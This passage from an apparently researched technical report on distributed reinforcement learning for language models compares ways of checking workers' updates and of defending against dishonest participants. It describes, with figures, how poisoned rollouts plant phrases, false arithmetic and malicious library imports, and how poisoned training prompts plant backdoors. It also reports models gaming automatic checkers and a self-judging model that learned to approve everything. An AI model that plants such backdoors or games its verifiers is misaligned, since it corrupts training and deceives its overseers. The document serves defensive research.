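A trainer can also skip the question of how a worker computed its update and measure whether the update helps. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, do this with a system called Gauntlet, which they used to pretrain a 1.2-billion-parameter language model on ordinary text. A validator scores worker $p$'s pseudo-gradient $\Delta_p$ by how much a small step along it reduces the model's error on a sample of data $D$:

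$$\text{score}_p = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta \Delta_p, D)$$

$L$ is the error and $\beta$ sets the size of the step. To catch workers that copy someone else's update, the validator gives each worker its own data and computes the score on both that data and a random sample. An update computed from the assigned data should usually help more on that data than on the random sample. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter pretraining run that used the same system.

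Gauntlet deliberately allows workers to depart from the standard procedure if the result is better, for example by processing extra data. A good score therefore doesn't show that a worker followed the protocol. It also provides little evidence of whether a worker has planted a behaviour that doesn't affect the sampled text.

The validator in the 1.2-billion-parameter run scored only five workers per round, while the system combined updates from the 15 with the best ratings. The system therefore chose at least ten of those updates based on their workers' past performance. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a worker could do serious damage with one bad update before its rating fell. They reduce this risk by scaling all updates to the same length before combining them.

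This method would be much less efficient for reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the validator measures the error on the same text before and after the update, so most of the random variation cancels. In reinforcement learning, the validator has to estimate the average reward of each version of the policy from new rollouts, which vary randomly. If a policy succeeds half the time and an update raises its success rate by 0.1 percentage points, the validator needs about two million rollouts from each version for the difference to be twice its standard error.

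A validator could instead measure whether the update makes the successful rollouts in a fixed set more likely. This takes little compute, but the test for copying would then need the worker's own rollouts, since those are the data assigned to that worker.

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) compares each worker's update with one that the trainer computes from a small trusted dataset. If $g_0$ is the trainer's update and $g_i$ is worker $i$'s, the worker's trust score is the cosine of the angle between them, or zero if the cosine is negative. The trainer scales every $g_i$ to the length of $g_0$, then averages the scaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

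FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority because it compares workers' updates with a trusted update. With fewer than 100 trusted examples and 60% of workers malicious, it trained a handwritten-digit classifier to a 4% error rate, the same as plain averaging reached without an attack. The attackers knew the rule and optimised their updates against it.

FLTrust doesn't need the workers' rollouts, but the trainer has to generate its own, and policy gradients are noisy. If the trainer generates 100 rollouts from the earlier policy that earns a reward in 1% of attempts, there is a 37% chance that none succeeds. Without a baseline, the trainer's gradient is then zero and has no direction to compare the workers' updates with.

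Noise also distorts the trust scores even when the trainer has a usable gradient. In a model with billions of weights, independent noise in two estimates is likely to be almost perpendicular. If the noise in each estimate is ten times as long as the true gradient, the cosine between the trainer's update and an honest worker's is only about 0.01. Attackers who pool enough rollouts to remove their own noise could score about 0.1. They could then add a harmful component, perpendicular to the true gradient and equal to it in length, and still get seven times the weight of an honest worker.

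The table compares the four main ways to check updates.

| Check | What a pass shows | Extra work | Needs the worker's rollouts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refereed recomputation (Arun and colleagues) | The arithmetic is correct, if one worker on the job is honest | At least as much again as the original job | Yes, or an exact way to regenerate them |
| Random audits (Gorbunov and colleagues) | The arithmetic is correct for the sampled update | An eighth of the computing power in the main test | Yes, or an exact way to regenerate them |
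| Effect on error (Lidin and colleagues) | The update helps on the sampled data | Small in pretraining, potentially huge if measured by new rollouts | For the test against copying |
| Comparison with a trusted update (Cao and colleagues) | The update points roughly the same way as the trainer's | One more update per round, from trusted data | No, but the trainer must generate its own |

### How checks and robust rules divide the work

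A check can end an attack by getting the worker banned, and a robust rule can limit the damage until then. Suppose the rule lets an attacker move the policy by at most $d$ per round, and validators catch the attacker with probability $q$ per round. The attack then lasts $1/q$ rounds on average, so the expected total damage is at most $d/q$. With the 7.5% chance from the example of 16 workers, this is about $13d$. One enormous update could ruin the policy if there were no rule, and an attacker could keep pushing for as long as training lasts if there were no checks.

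Gorbunov and colleagues prove a version of this for their system, which combines random audits with centred clipping. Suppose training continues until the gradient's expected squared length is at most $\epsilon^2$. In an earlier analysis of clipping without audits, the number of steps that attackers add grows as $1/\epsilon^4$. With audits and bans, it grows only as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies these extra steps by four instead of 16. The steps needed because of noise in honest workers' gradients still grow as $1/\epsilon^4$, so the steps that attackers add become a negligible share of the total if training continues for long enough.

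The result assumes that banned attackers can't come back. For networks that accept new members, Gorbunov and colleagues suggest requiring each newcomer to compute correct gradients for many steps before its updates count. Someone with many false identities would then have to do this work for each one, so their influence would depend on their computing power.

The same division applies to rollouts. Validators can remove completions that came from the wrong model, answered the wrong prompt or were submitted with a false reward. The trainer's limits on advantages and probability ratios then restrict the influence of the remaining completions. If the network also fixes the sampling seed, a worker that follows the protocol has almost no choice over the text it submits.

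A worker sees its completions before it uploads them, so it can still withhold results it dislikes by pretending to lose its connection. Neither a proof about the submitted text nor a robust rule for combining updates can recover what is missing. The trainer can send the same prompt and seed to another worker, whose completion should begin the same way. If rounding later makes that completion diverge, it will still be an honest sample. The trainer can also exclude workers that disconnect too often, although some of them will have bad connections.

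## What have poisoned rollouts done in experiments?

A worker can answer its assigned prompt correctly and still put something unwanted in the text. Limits on advantages cap the influence of such a completion, but we can't tell from them how quickly a policy will learn the unwanted part. Blagoev and colleagues measured this with one dishonest node in four, and found that honest models put a planted phrase in nearly every completion after about 40 rounds of training.

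### Four attacks in a network with no trainer

The experiments used the arrangement without a trainer, with four nodes, one of them dishonest. In each round, the nodes shared 12 completions for each of 32 prompts. The models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. The models learned to solve math problems, either in words or by writing short programs. A completion earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise.

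The dishonest node carried out four attacks, each with a different aim. Blagoev and colleagues measured each attack's success by what the honest models wrote on their own.

| Aim of the attack | Effect on honest models |
|---|---|
| Insert a fixed phrase | Nearly 100% of completions contained it within about 40 rounds |
| Teach false arithmetic (2 + 2 = 5) | Around 90% of completions that used the sum got it wrong in this way |
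| Import an unnecessary code library | Over 50% of programs ran the planted code |
| Lengthen the output | Completions became more than twice as long |

Some outcomes that counted as failed attacks were still harmful. Honest workers' models sometimes wrote that 2 + 2 = 3, which didn't count because the attacker wanted 5. In the coding experiment, they sometimes imported the attacker's library without using it, or called a function that the library didn't contain. Importing a library in Python runs its code, so an attacker who owns the library may need nothing more than the import. A trainer can block this attack by testing programs in an isolated environment that contains only approved libraries. A program with the planted import then crashes and earns no reward.

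Some attacks were easier to notice than others. The false sum barely affected performance on most problems but sharply lowered accuracy on those that required adding or multiplying 2 and 2, so a trainer watching only the average reward could easily miss it. The code attack noticeably lowered the honest models' rewards, and the planted phrase lowered them slightly.

Longer outputs waste computing power because they take more computation both to generate and to learn from. An attack that doubles the length of outputs could roughly double the computation needed for training. The experiments capped the prompt and answer together at 1,024 tokens, and raising the cap to 1,536 did not make the outputs much longer.

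With 3-billion-parameter models, success rates passed 50% after about 20 rounds, except for the code import. Blagoev and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models quickly correct the behaviour. Most attacks took longer to work than on the smaller models, but the lengthening attack worked better on the larger ones.

### Why a correct answer carries the rest with it

A correct answer raises the probability of everything written on the way to it, because all of a completion's tokens share one advantage. The total push toward a planted phrase comes from all the completions that contain it. If $k$ completions in a group do, their advantages add up to

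$$k \cdot \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{planted}} - \bar{r}_{\text{group}}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}_{\text{planted}}$ is their average reward, $\bar{r}_{\text{group}}$ is the average for the whole group, and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. The sum is positive only if the completions with the phrase do better than average. If they were right exactly as often as the others, the correct ones would push the policy toward the phrase and the wrong ones would push it away equally hard.

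The attacker therefore needs many correct answers. Blagoev and colleagues assume that it gets them from the dataset or another source, such as a model that can already do the task. This is easy if a network trains on public problems with published answers. Without an answer key, the attacker must solve the problems more reliably than the policy does, which gets harder as the policy improves.

Vertical assignment relaxes the requirement, because the worker writes the whole group and so also controls its average. Blagoev and colleagues calculate that poisoning half of such a group has the greatest effect. If a share $x$ of the completions is poisoned and correct and the rest fail, the push is proportional to $\sqrt{x(1-x)}$, so poisoning one fifth of the group is still 80% as strong as poisoning half.

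The table compares the two kinds of assignment when the dishonest worker supplies a quarter of all completions. Each entry is the total advantage of the poisoned completions, averaged over all prompts. Under horizontal assignment, the worker supplies three correct, poisoned completions in each group of 12. Under vertical assignment, it supplies every completion for a quarter of the prompts and poisons half of each of those groups.

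| Share of honest completions that are correct | Horizontal assignment | Vertical assignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| One third | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Two thirds | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Eight ninths | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Horizontal assignment harms the network more when the problems are hard for the policy, and vertical assignment harms it more when they are easy. In a calculation with simulated rewards, Blagoev and colleagues also found that horizontal assignment does less harm as the problems get easier. They conclude that the attack is still strong when honest completions earn an average reward of 0.4.

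A smaller malicious share weakens the attack, but not always in proportion. If all the honest completions fail, one poisoned completion in 12 has an advantage of 3.3, which is 64% of the combined advantage of three. When most honest completions succeed, cutting the malicious share to a third cuts the attack's strength to roughly a third. Under vertical assignment, the attack's strength is always proportional to the share of prompts that the dishonest worker answers.

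The attacker's choice of prompts mattered only for the false arithmetic. The sum 2 + 2 is rare in the training problems, so the attacker used only questions that involved it. Workers don't have this choice in a network that assigns prompts at random. The phrase and the code library fitted any problem, so the attacker could insert them wherever it was asked to contribute.

The policy keeps what it has learned from the attacker even after the attacker is removed. A reward that checks only the final answer gives correct completions the same score with or without the phrase. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that even when a model starts with several equally likely correct answers, GRPO amplifies whichever one is overrepresented by chance, until the model gives almost no other answer. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a milder effect, in which training makes accepted answers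 more likely overall without changing their relative proportions. Under either description, training does not select against the phrase, so the trainer would have to restore earlier weights or train against it.

### What the two defences stop

The first defence is for networks in which every node holds the same weights, which should include any network with a single trainer. Language models often choose each token from a shortlist of the most likely candidates. A node can run a received completion through its own model and reject it if any token is not on that shortlist. Over 20 rounds, this check caught 100% of completions with the planted phrase but only 21.5% of those with the false sum. The phrase was very unlikely in the middle of a mathematics problem, but "5" is likely enough after "2 + 2 =" to make the shortlist.

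Blagoev and colleagues point out that a shared seed and reproducible computation would close this gap, but they did not implement them. The shortlist check also has to be in place from the start, because once a policy has learned a phrase, the phrase is likely under that policy and the check accepts it.

The second defence is for nodes with different models, whose probabilities can't be compared in this way. A separate language model checks each completion for mistakes and irrelevant material. If it finds any, the completion's reward becomes 0. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, this caught 91.7% of completions with the phrase and 95.2% of those with the false sum.

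Setting the reward to 0 deters the phrase more than discarding the completion would, because it can give the phrase a negative advantage. Suppose a group has three poisoned completions and nine honest ones, and three of the honest ones are correct. Without a judge, the poisoned completions have a total advantage of +3.0. If the judge rejects each with a probability of 91.7%, the expected total is −1.3, so training discourages the phrase. But if all the honest completions fail, a rejected completion scores the same as they do and gets little or no negative advantage. The expected total is then about +0.65, which is an eighth of what it would be without a judge but still favours the attacker.

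The judge also slowed learning. Its instructions require every calculation to be right, so an honest completion that reaches the correct answer despite a slip can lose its reward. Early in training, when few completions succeed, wrongly rejecting one can remove a group's only useful signal. In their first account of the work, Blagoev and colleagues also said they had not managed to use the judge for coding tasks.

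In the July 2026 version of their paper, Blagoev and colleagues report that the defences prevent every attack except the one that lengthens outputs. That attack adds text that is unnecessary but correct, and that need not be improbable. A reward that penalises length, such as INTELLECT-2's, would be a more direct remedy.

Several simpler defences failed. Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour barely slowed the attack, and it harmed honest learning. When the model in training served as its own judge, it received no reward for judging correctly and learned to approve everything. Models asked to rewrite incoming completions sometimes removed the planted material and sometimes copied it.

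None of the experiments tested the two defences against an attacker who tried to evade them. Blagoev and colleagues note that text in a completion might manipulate the judge, but leave such attacks to future work. They also suggest that completions with nothing visibly wrong could still pass on a behaviour through subtle patterns. If this worked here, a judge would be unable to detect it from the text.

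### Would a robust rule notice?

A filter that flags unusual rewards will miss these completions, because their answers are correct. Their rewards are unusual only when most honest completions fail, and a filter that removed them then would also remove the rare honest successes.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a more general limit. Two cases can have the same reward function even though every rewarded answer is good in one and some are bad in the other. The function gives the same rewards in both cases, so training proceeds identically. An alarm that uses only the training record must therefore go off as often when every rewarded answer is good as when some are bad.

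The theorem concerns wrong answers that an automatic checker accepts, but its argument also applies to correct answers with planted text if those count as "bad". The solution is additional information about some of the accepted answers, which Moya and colleagues show can come from auditing a sample. They used audits to reduce accepted errors in a language model and raise its share of correct answers. The judge in the poisoning experiments is an imperfect audit of this kind.

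Honest workers can also submit bad completions that earn full reward. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found that, with no attacker involved, models trained with automatic checkers learned to take shortcuts the checker would accept instead of working out a general rule. A network that banned every worker whose completions contained such shortcuts might mostly be punishing honest workers for running the policy.

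A planted phrase changes a worker's gradient even if it doesn't change the reward, so a robust rule applied to each worker's gradient has more information to use. No one appears to have published a test of such a rule on GRPO gradients from poisoned completions. Blagoev and colleagues say that robust rules don't directly apply because their nodes exchange text instead of numbers, but a node that has the text can compute the gradients itself. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gradients from four senders would take up only about 12 gigabytes, so the experiment would be practical.

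The result is hard to predict. At first, only the dishonest worker's gradient pushes toward the phrase, so the coordinate-wise median might remove most of that push. However, each node in the experiments supplied only 96 completions per round, and noise in the honest gradients could still let the attacker have some influence. If honest models began to use the phrase, their gradients would reinforce it too, and clean gradients would no longer be the majority.

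The nearest evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn to imitate example answers. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) tested robust rules on an 8-billion-parameter model with ten participants, three of them malicious. On one safety measure, plain averaging scored 51.7, the trimmed mean 51.5 and MultiKrum 60.2. With a different mix of data, both robust rules did worse than plain averaging. But only three randomly chosen participants took part in each round, so malicious participants were the majority in about 18% of rounds. Krum's guarantee requires at least five participants to tolerate one attacker, so it did not cover this test.

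In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) studied 16 nodes that exchanged small sets of trained weights. One attacker planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Its neighbours showed the behaviour 48% to 63% of the time on average, although their own training data contained no poisoned examples. A detector that looked for unusual updates missed up to a quarter of the attacker's updates and rejected over a third of the honest ones.

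Biswas and colleagues did much better by testing what each update made the model do. Each node prompted the model with the update installed and pooled its findings with other recipients. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to at most 2.2% while rejecting no more than 4.7% of honest updates. The tests targeted backdoors that make a model refuse requests, and other behaviours might need different tests. Still, the result raises doubt that comparing vectors is the best way to find planted behaviour. *PoCQ* (2026) also warns that its own defence, a geometric test, can't identify an update designed to stay within the normal range.

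### Poisoning the tasks instead of the answers

An attacker who can add tasks to the training set can plant a backdoor without writing any completions. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, did this with 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the training data. They did not change the reward function, and the policy wrote every response.

The experiments covered five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and coding. With the trigger present, the poisoned models gave harmful responses 60% to 76% of the time, compared with 9% to 25% for the original models. Without the trigger, their safety scores were within one point of those of models trained on clean data. Their performance on ordinary tasks was also similar, so neither standard safety tests nor the usual accuracy figures would have revealed the backdoor.

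The same number of poisoned prompts had about the same effect in training sets of different sizes, so adding clean data did not help. The defences that Guo and colleagues tried reduced the attack's success by only about 10% on average. One weakness of the attack is its trigger, a long set of instructions that is easier to find than a single word.

Checks on rollouts would not catch this attack, because every completion comes from the policy and would pass hidden-state proofs, probability tests and shared-seed checks. But the attack depends on control over the tasks, which a worker lacks if the trainer assigns its prompts. The trainer has to protect the task list, especially if it accepts tasks from outside contributors. A network that lets workers choose their own prompts should at least limit them to an approved list. Even then, a worker could choose the listed prompts that suit it best,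 as the false-arithmetic attack showed.

Contamination can also enter before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed ways to cheat a checker. In later reinforcement learning, models that had seen more of these examples started cheating earlier and cheated more often. The number of cheating examples rose along with their share, from 100 to 400, so the experiment could not separate the effects of the two. Its results therefore don't conflict with the finding that the number of poisoned prompts matters more than their share.

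Attacks at different stages of training may reinforce each other. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined poisoned fine-tuning data with a poisoned reward model, a network trained to score answers. In one common training pipeline, the attacks worked only in combination. Poisoned rollouts might similarly strengthen something already present in the starting model, but this experiment did not test that.

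### How far the results generalise

Blagoev and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 0.00002, twenty times the rate that Guo and colleagues used. A lower rate changes the model less in each round, so a planted phrase would probably take longer to spread. Their nodes also made only one update from each batch, without clipping to slow the rise in probability of unlikely tokens. Their 40-round result is evidence that the attack can be fast, but it doesn't predict how long an attack on a large network would take.

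The dishonest node also wrote an unusually large share of the completions, a quarter of the total. To supply the same share of INTELLECT-2's batch, an attacker would need to get 1,024 completions per round past that network's validators. The validators' tests of token probabilities might catch a crude phrase but miss a plausible, incorrect sum.

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes a further weakness in networks that split one model's layers among several workers. A worker that holds only some of the middle layers and cannot read the training text can still plant a backdoor. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, but the paper argues that the attack would also work in reinforcement learning. Checking completions would not stop the attack, because the worker interferes with the model directly.

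Model ability may matter more than model size. The small models in the phrase and arithmetic experiments wrote mostly gibberish at first, so few honest completions competed with the poisoned ones that had correct answers. A network that starts with a capable model and gives it problems it can usually solve is much less exposed, at least under horizontal assignment. But a policy learns little from problems it already solves, so the trainer will tend to choose harder ones. Honest successes are rare again on those problems, and an attacker who has the answers regains most of the advantage.

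## When is it still worth letting workers compute updates?

Letting workers compute updates still makes sense when participants have data they cannot share, or when a network generates more useful rollouts than its trainer can learn from. It can also remove the need for a trusted trainer and sometimes reduce bandwidth, but a network that exchanges rollouts can usually get those benefits with fewer resources.

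### Data that cannot leave its owner

Researchers proposed federated reinforcement learning partly for institutions, such as hospitals, that cannot pool their records. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, argue that the same problem affects language models. If a doctor rates a model's answer to a diagnostic question, sending that rating to a central server may breach privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR or America's HIPAA. According to *FedMOA* (2026), earlier federated reinforcement learning was largely limited to small or linear models. *FedMOA*, *FGRPO* (2026) and *Fed-GRPO* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) all extend it to GRPO training of language models.

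The privacy argument doesn't apply to most open networks. A stranger who runs a published policy on a public mathematics problem has nothing private to protect. Privacy matters when workers supply the tasks as well as the computation, and those workers are likely to be identifiable institutions that can sign contracts with each other.

A gradient also reveals some of the data it was computed from. A language model first looks up a row of numbers in a table for each token in the text. If the model uses a separate table for its output, the gradient for the lookup table is zero in every row whose token did not appear in the batch, so the trainer can see which tokens a hospital's records contained. The trainer could also search for text that would produce the gradient it received, much as Bouaziz and colleagues searched for images that produced a chosen gradient.

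The usual remedies weaken the defences against dishonest workers. One adds random noise to each update. If this noise is as large as the existing sampling noise, the standard deviation of honest updates rises by 41%, and so does the error a robust rule allows. Another remedy, secure aggregation, uses cryptography to show the trainer only the sum of the updates. A median or trimmed mean needs the individual updates, so the trainer can't apply either in the ordinary way.

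Workers who keep their rollouts private can also hide misconduct. Fed-GRPO weights each client's update by the standard deviation of its rewards, because the policy can learn more from clients with more varied rewards. The clients report this number themselves. Suppose four clients report values that add up to 1.0, and the fifth client's true value is 0.1. If the fifth client reports honestly, it gets 9% of the weight. If it reports 0.5, the highest value possible with rewards of 0 and 1, it gets 33%. If the server doesn't cap the reports, the client can claim 100 and get 99%. A trainer that had the rollouts could calculate the standard deviation itself.

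Robust rules also work least well here, because institutions with different patients or customers have different honest gradients. Jiang and colleagues note that a malicious update may look exactly like one from an honest participant with unusual preferences, and they consider distinguishing the two an unsolved problem. The privacy case is therefore strongest for a small group of known institutions that have reasons outside the protocol to behave honestly.

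### Doing without a trusted trainer

FedPG-BR and most other robust methods need a server that everyone trusts. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) removes that need with DecByzPG, in which every worker holds its own copy of the policy.

1. A shared random draw tells all workers whether to generate a large or a small batch of rollouts.
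2. Each worker estimates the policy gradient from its own batch. In small-batch rounds, it reuses its previous estimate and corrects it for the change in the policy.
3. The workers send their estimates to each other, and each worker combines what it receives with a robust rule and updates its copy.
4. The workers exchange their updated copies several times and move them closer together.

The last step is necessary because a dishonest worker can send different vectors to different recipients, which would make honest workers' copies drift apart. Each exchange at least halves the largest distance between any two copies in a large group of honest workers, and the procedure limits how far the average of those copies can shift.

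DecByzPG tolerates dishonesty in fewer than a quarter of workers, compared with fewer than half for the version with a server. One of its assumptions is milder than FedPG-BR's, because it limits only the variance of rollouts' gradients and not every rollout. But it assumes that all workers can message each other in synchronised rounds, and that a dishonest worker cannot corrupt the copy of the policy it carries from one round to the next. Either condition would be hard to guarantee in an open network.

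To bring the expected squared length of the gradient down to $\epsilon^2$, each of $n$ workers needs a number of rollouts of order

$$\frac{\alpha^{3/2}}{\epsilon^4} + \frac{\alpha^{1/2}}{n\,\epsilon^4} + \frac{\alpha^{1/2}}{n^{1/2}\epsilon^3} + \frac{1}{n\,\epsilon^3}$$

where $\alpha$ is the dishonest share. If everyone is honest, only the last term remains, and doubling the network halves each worker's job. Otherwise, the first term doesn't shrink as the network grows. A worker training alone with the same method needs about $1/\epsilon^3$ rollouts. With three dishonest workers in 13, and ignoring constants, the bound for the network is worse than this once $\epsilon$ falls below about 0.19. With a trusted server, the first two terms disappear, and each worker needs only about a fifth as many rollouts as it would alone.

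The experimental results were more favourable. Jordan and colleagues trained small policies to balance a pole and land a spacecraft, with three dishonest workers out of 13, the most the theorem allows. The attackers chose random actions, sent large random vectors, or sent vectors that nearly cancelled the honest ones. Under all three attacks, DecByzPG did almost as well as plain averaging without an attack, and it learned faster than one honest worker training alone. Unlike the Normalized attack of Fang and colleagues, none of these attacks searched for the most damaging direction that the robust rule would accept.

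This method requires too much communication for large language models. When 13 workers each send the others a copy of a 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, they send 156 messages of 64 gigabytes, or about 10 terabytes in total. The number of exchanges grows with the logarithm of the batch size times the number of workers, so one training step could plausibly take ten exchanges, which would require about 100 terabytes of traffic.

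Workers can do without a trainer and send much less data if they exchange text instead of updates. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes SAPO, the method behind RL Swarm, an open network run by the company Gensyn. Each node broadcasts questions, the correct answers and its own completions, then trains its own model on a mixture of its completions and other nodes'. Nodes don't need to have the same weights, so they can run models of different sizes and designs.

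In a controlled test, eight half-billion-parameter models each trained on eight sets of completions per round, one set per question. When every model used only its own completions, the total reward over the run was 562. It rose to 854 when two of the eight sets came from other models, 1,093 when four did, and 946 when six did. Some of this gain may come from selection rather than sharing, because models that drew from the shared pool could skip sets with no learning signal, while isolated models could not. Models that relied mostly on others' completions repeatedly learned and then forgot.

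A later demonstration included thousands of nodes run by volunteers. After about 175 rounds, one type of model did significantly better when trained in the network than alone. A stronger model of similar size did about equally well either way.

Amico and colleagues leave to future work the question of how to defend networks without trust. SAPO needs such defences because each node supplies the answer key and checking instructions along with its completions, so a dishonest node could send a false answer key and completions that match it. Nodes also can't check completions by testing whether the right policy wrote them, since the network allows any policy, and even human writers.

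This kind of network doesn't produce one shared model, either. *F-TIS* (2026) points out that even when nodes start with identical models and exchange only completions, their models will drift apart because their hardware rounds sums differently. This drift would gradually weaken any defence that relies on nodes having the same weights.

If a network's participants want one model but don't trust its trainer, they can also publish the rollouts and have a second party repeat the trainer's calculation, using a method such as Arun and colleagues' refereed recomputation. With INTELLECT-2's split of computation between training and rollouts, this adds about 18% to the total, plus the overhead of making the arithmetic reproducible.

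### When learning becomes the bottleneck

INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as much computation to generate rollouts as to learn from them. At that ratio, one training machine could keep up with four or five equally efficient workers, so a network of 1,000 workers would need about 220 training machines under the trainer's control. Few organisations that rely on volunteers' hardware could provide that many, which is a strong reason to let workers compute updates.

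The ratio of generation to training computation depends on how many rollouts the trainer discards. Hard problems produce many groups of rollouts with no successes, which provide no learning signal. If only a tenth as many groups were useful, generation would take 45 times as much computation as training, and 22 training machines would be enough. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share of computation to keep growing as models attempt harder tasks.

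Either generating rollouts or training on them can be the slower stage. In INTELLECT-2's run with longer completions, workers took about 29 minutes to produce a verified batch after receiving new weights, and the trainer took about 21 minutes to process one. In the run with shorter completions, both stages took about 22 minutes. In grail, the trainer can't keep up with the workers. Templar Research reports that this trainer spends much of each window waiting for uploads and downloads, so better scheduling could raise its capacity without any help from workers.

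Moving the learning step to workers would exclude many of them, because training a model takes much more memory than running it. At four bytes per number, the weights, gradient and Adam's two running averages for a 32-billion-parameter model take 512 gigabytes. Running the same model at two bytes per weight takes 64 gigabytes plus some working memory. Workers could instead train an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the rest of the model fixed. Jiang and colleagues note that this cuts the number of trained weights by over 99%, but it also restricts how training can change the model.

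A compromise is to divide the learning step among a few trusted trainers and let anyone generate rollouts. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) give what they believe is the first demonstration that DiLoCo-style training, with several local steps between exchanges, works for reinforcement learning of language models. Their trainers exchange pseudo-gradients, while separate workers generate the rollouts. Because the trainers trust each other, this adds training capacity without requiring a robust rule for combining updates. However, *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that, in pretraining, exchanging updates less often makes the combined update worse.

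### What has to cross the network

Jordan and colleagues mention self-driving cars, whose recordings may contain too much video and sensor data to transfer. Updates to a small driving policy could be far smaller than its rollouts, so sending updates instead would save bandwidth.

For language models, an update is usually larger than the completions used to compute it. A completion of 10,000 tokens takes about 40 kilobytes at four bytes per token, and its TOPLOC proof adds about 80 more. An uncompressed update for a 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight is as large as 530,000 such completions with their proofs. INTELLECT-2 used only 4,096 completions per round from the entire network.

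Compression narrows the gap considerably. Language models usually store their weights in a 16-bit format that can't register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value. Miahi and Belilovsky found that reinforcement learning changes weights so slowly that about 99% of the stored values stay the same after a training step. Their method, PULSELoCo, sends only the parts of a pseudo-gradient large enough to change a stored value. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced each exchange from 30.5 gigabytes to 1.77, and the models learned as well as with ordinary DiLoCo.

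Fed-GRPO compresses updates by a factor of 32 without losing information, and by up to 621 if some loss of accuracy is acceptable. The table applies these ratios to a 32-billion-parameter model, assuming they hold at that size.

| What a worker sends | Size | Equivalent number of 10,000-token rollouts with proofs |
|---|---|---|
| One rollout with its proof | 120 kB | 1 |
| 4,096 rollouts with proofs | 0.49 GB | 4,096 |
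| Uncompressed update, two bytes per weight | 64 GB | 530,000 |
| PULSELoCo pseudo-gradient | 7.4 GB | 62,000 |
| Fed-GRPO update, compressed 32 times | 2 GB | 17,000 |
| Fed-GRPO update, compressed 621 times | 0.10 GB | 860 |

At the strongest compression, a worker that generates more than about 860 long completions between updates would send less data by returning an update instead of the completions. Sending updates could therefore save bandwidth for large workers, but not for someone contributing a single graphics card.

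Compression also makes dishonest updates harder to deal with. PULSELoCo saves the parts of an update that it doesn't send and adds them to the next one, so a validator also needs the leftovers from earlier rounds to reproduce an update. The coordinate-wise median is a problem too, because it returns zero for any weight that fewer than half of the workers change. If each worker sends only about one weight in 20, and different workers send different ones, the median will discard nearly everything. A robust rule would have to account for the missing entries.

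Workers in both designs must also download new weights, which are usually far larger than the rollouts they send back. INTELLECT-2 took 14 minutes on average to distribute its 62 gigabytes of weights. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sends only the changed values, which reduces each download for an 8-billion-parameter model from 15.6 gigabytes to 202 megabytes. Workers reconstruct exactly the same weights, and a worker that misses several rounds can catch up by applying the changes in order. Between machines in the United States and Canada, the transfer took 2.9 seconds over several parallel connections.

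With these smaller downloads, training across distant data centres ran within 9% of the estimated speed of a single data centre with a fast internal network. So slow weight delivery is no longer much of a reason to have workers take many local steps. Ruan and colleagues designed AuroraRL for rented machines that might fail, so an open network would still need to check the rollouts.

### What open networks use

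INTELLECT-2, grail and RL Swarm all exchange rollouts. As of late 2026, no open reinforcement learning network appears to accept policy gradients or pseudo-gradients from strangers, although one with an unpublished design could be operating.

Letting workers compute updates is workable in principle, since the Gauntlet system of Lidin and colleagues accepts strangers' pseudo-gradients for pretraining. But pretraining uses existing text, so nearly all of its computation goes into calculating updates, leaving little else to delegate. In reinforcement learning, workers can do most of the computation by generating rollouts, and the network can calculate the updates centrally.

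### Hybrid designs

A worker could upload its rollouts first and compute a gradient from them afterwards. The trainer would check the rollouts, discard the bad ones, set the advantages and tell the worker which gradient to compute. The trainer would then recompute a random sample of the returned gradients and compare them, allowing for small rounding differences.

If the trainer checked one gradient in ten, it would do about a tenth of the learning computation, so a network of 1,000 workers with INTELLECT-2's proportions would need about 22 training machines instead of 220. Sending the rollouts with each update would add little data, since even 4,096 long rollouts with proofs are less than 1% of the size of an uncompressed update.

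This hybrid lets the trainer reject individual rollouts and audit the arithmetic, but workers still need enough memory to train the model and enough bandwidth to send an update. A false gradient can affect the policy before an audit catches its sender, so the trainer would still want a robust rule for combining updates or a limit on each update's length. The hybrid is therefore worth considering mainly when the learning step is the bottleneck. It doesn't help with privacy, because the trainer sees the rollouts.

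Evolution strategies avoid gradients altogether. In the basic algorithm that *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applies to language models, the system makes $N$ copies of the model, adds different random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to the weights of each, and measures the average reward $R_i$ of each copy. It then moves the weights toward the noise that worked best:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{R}_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

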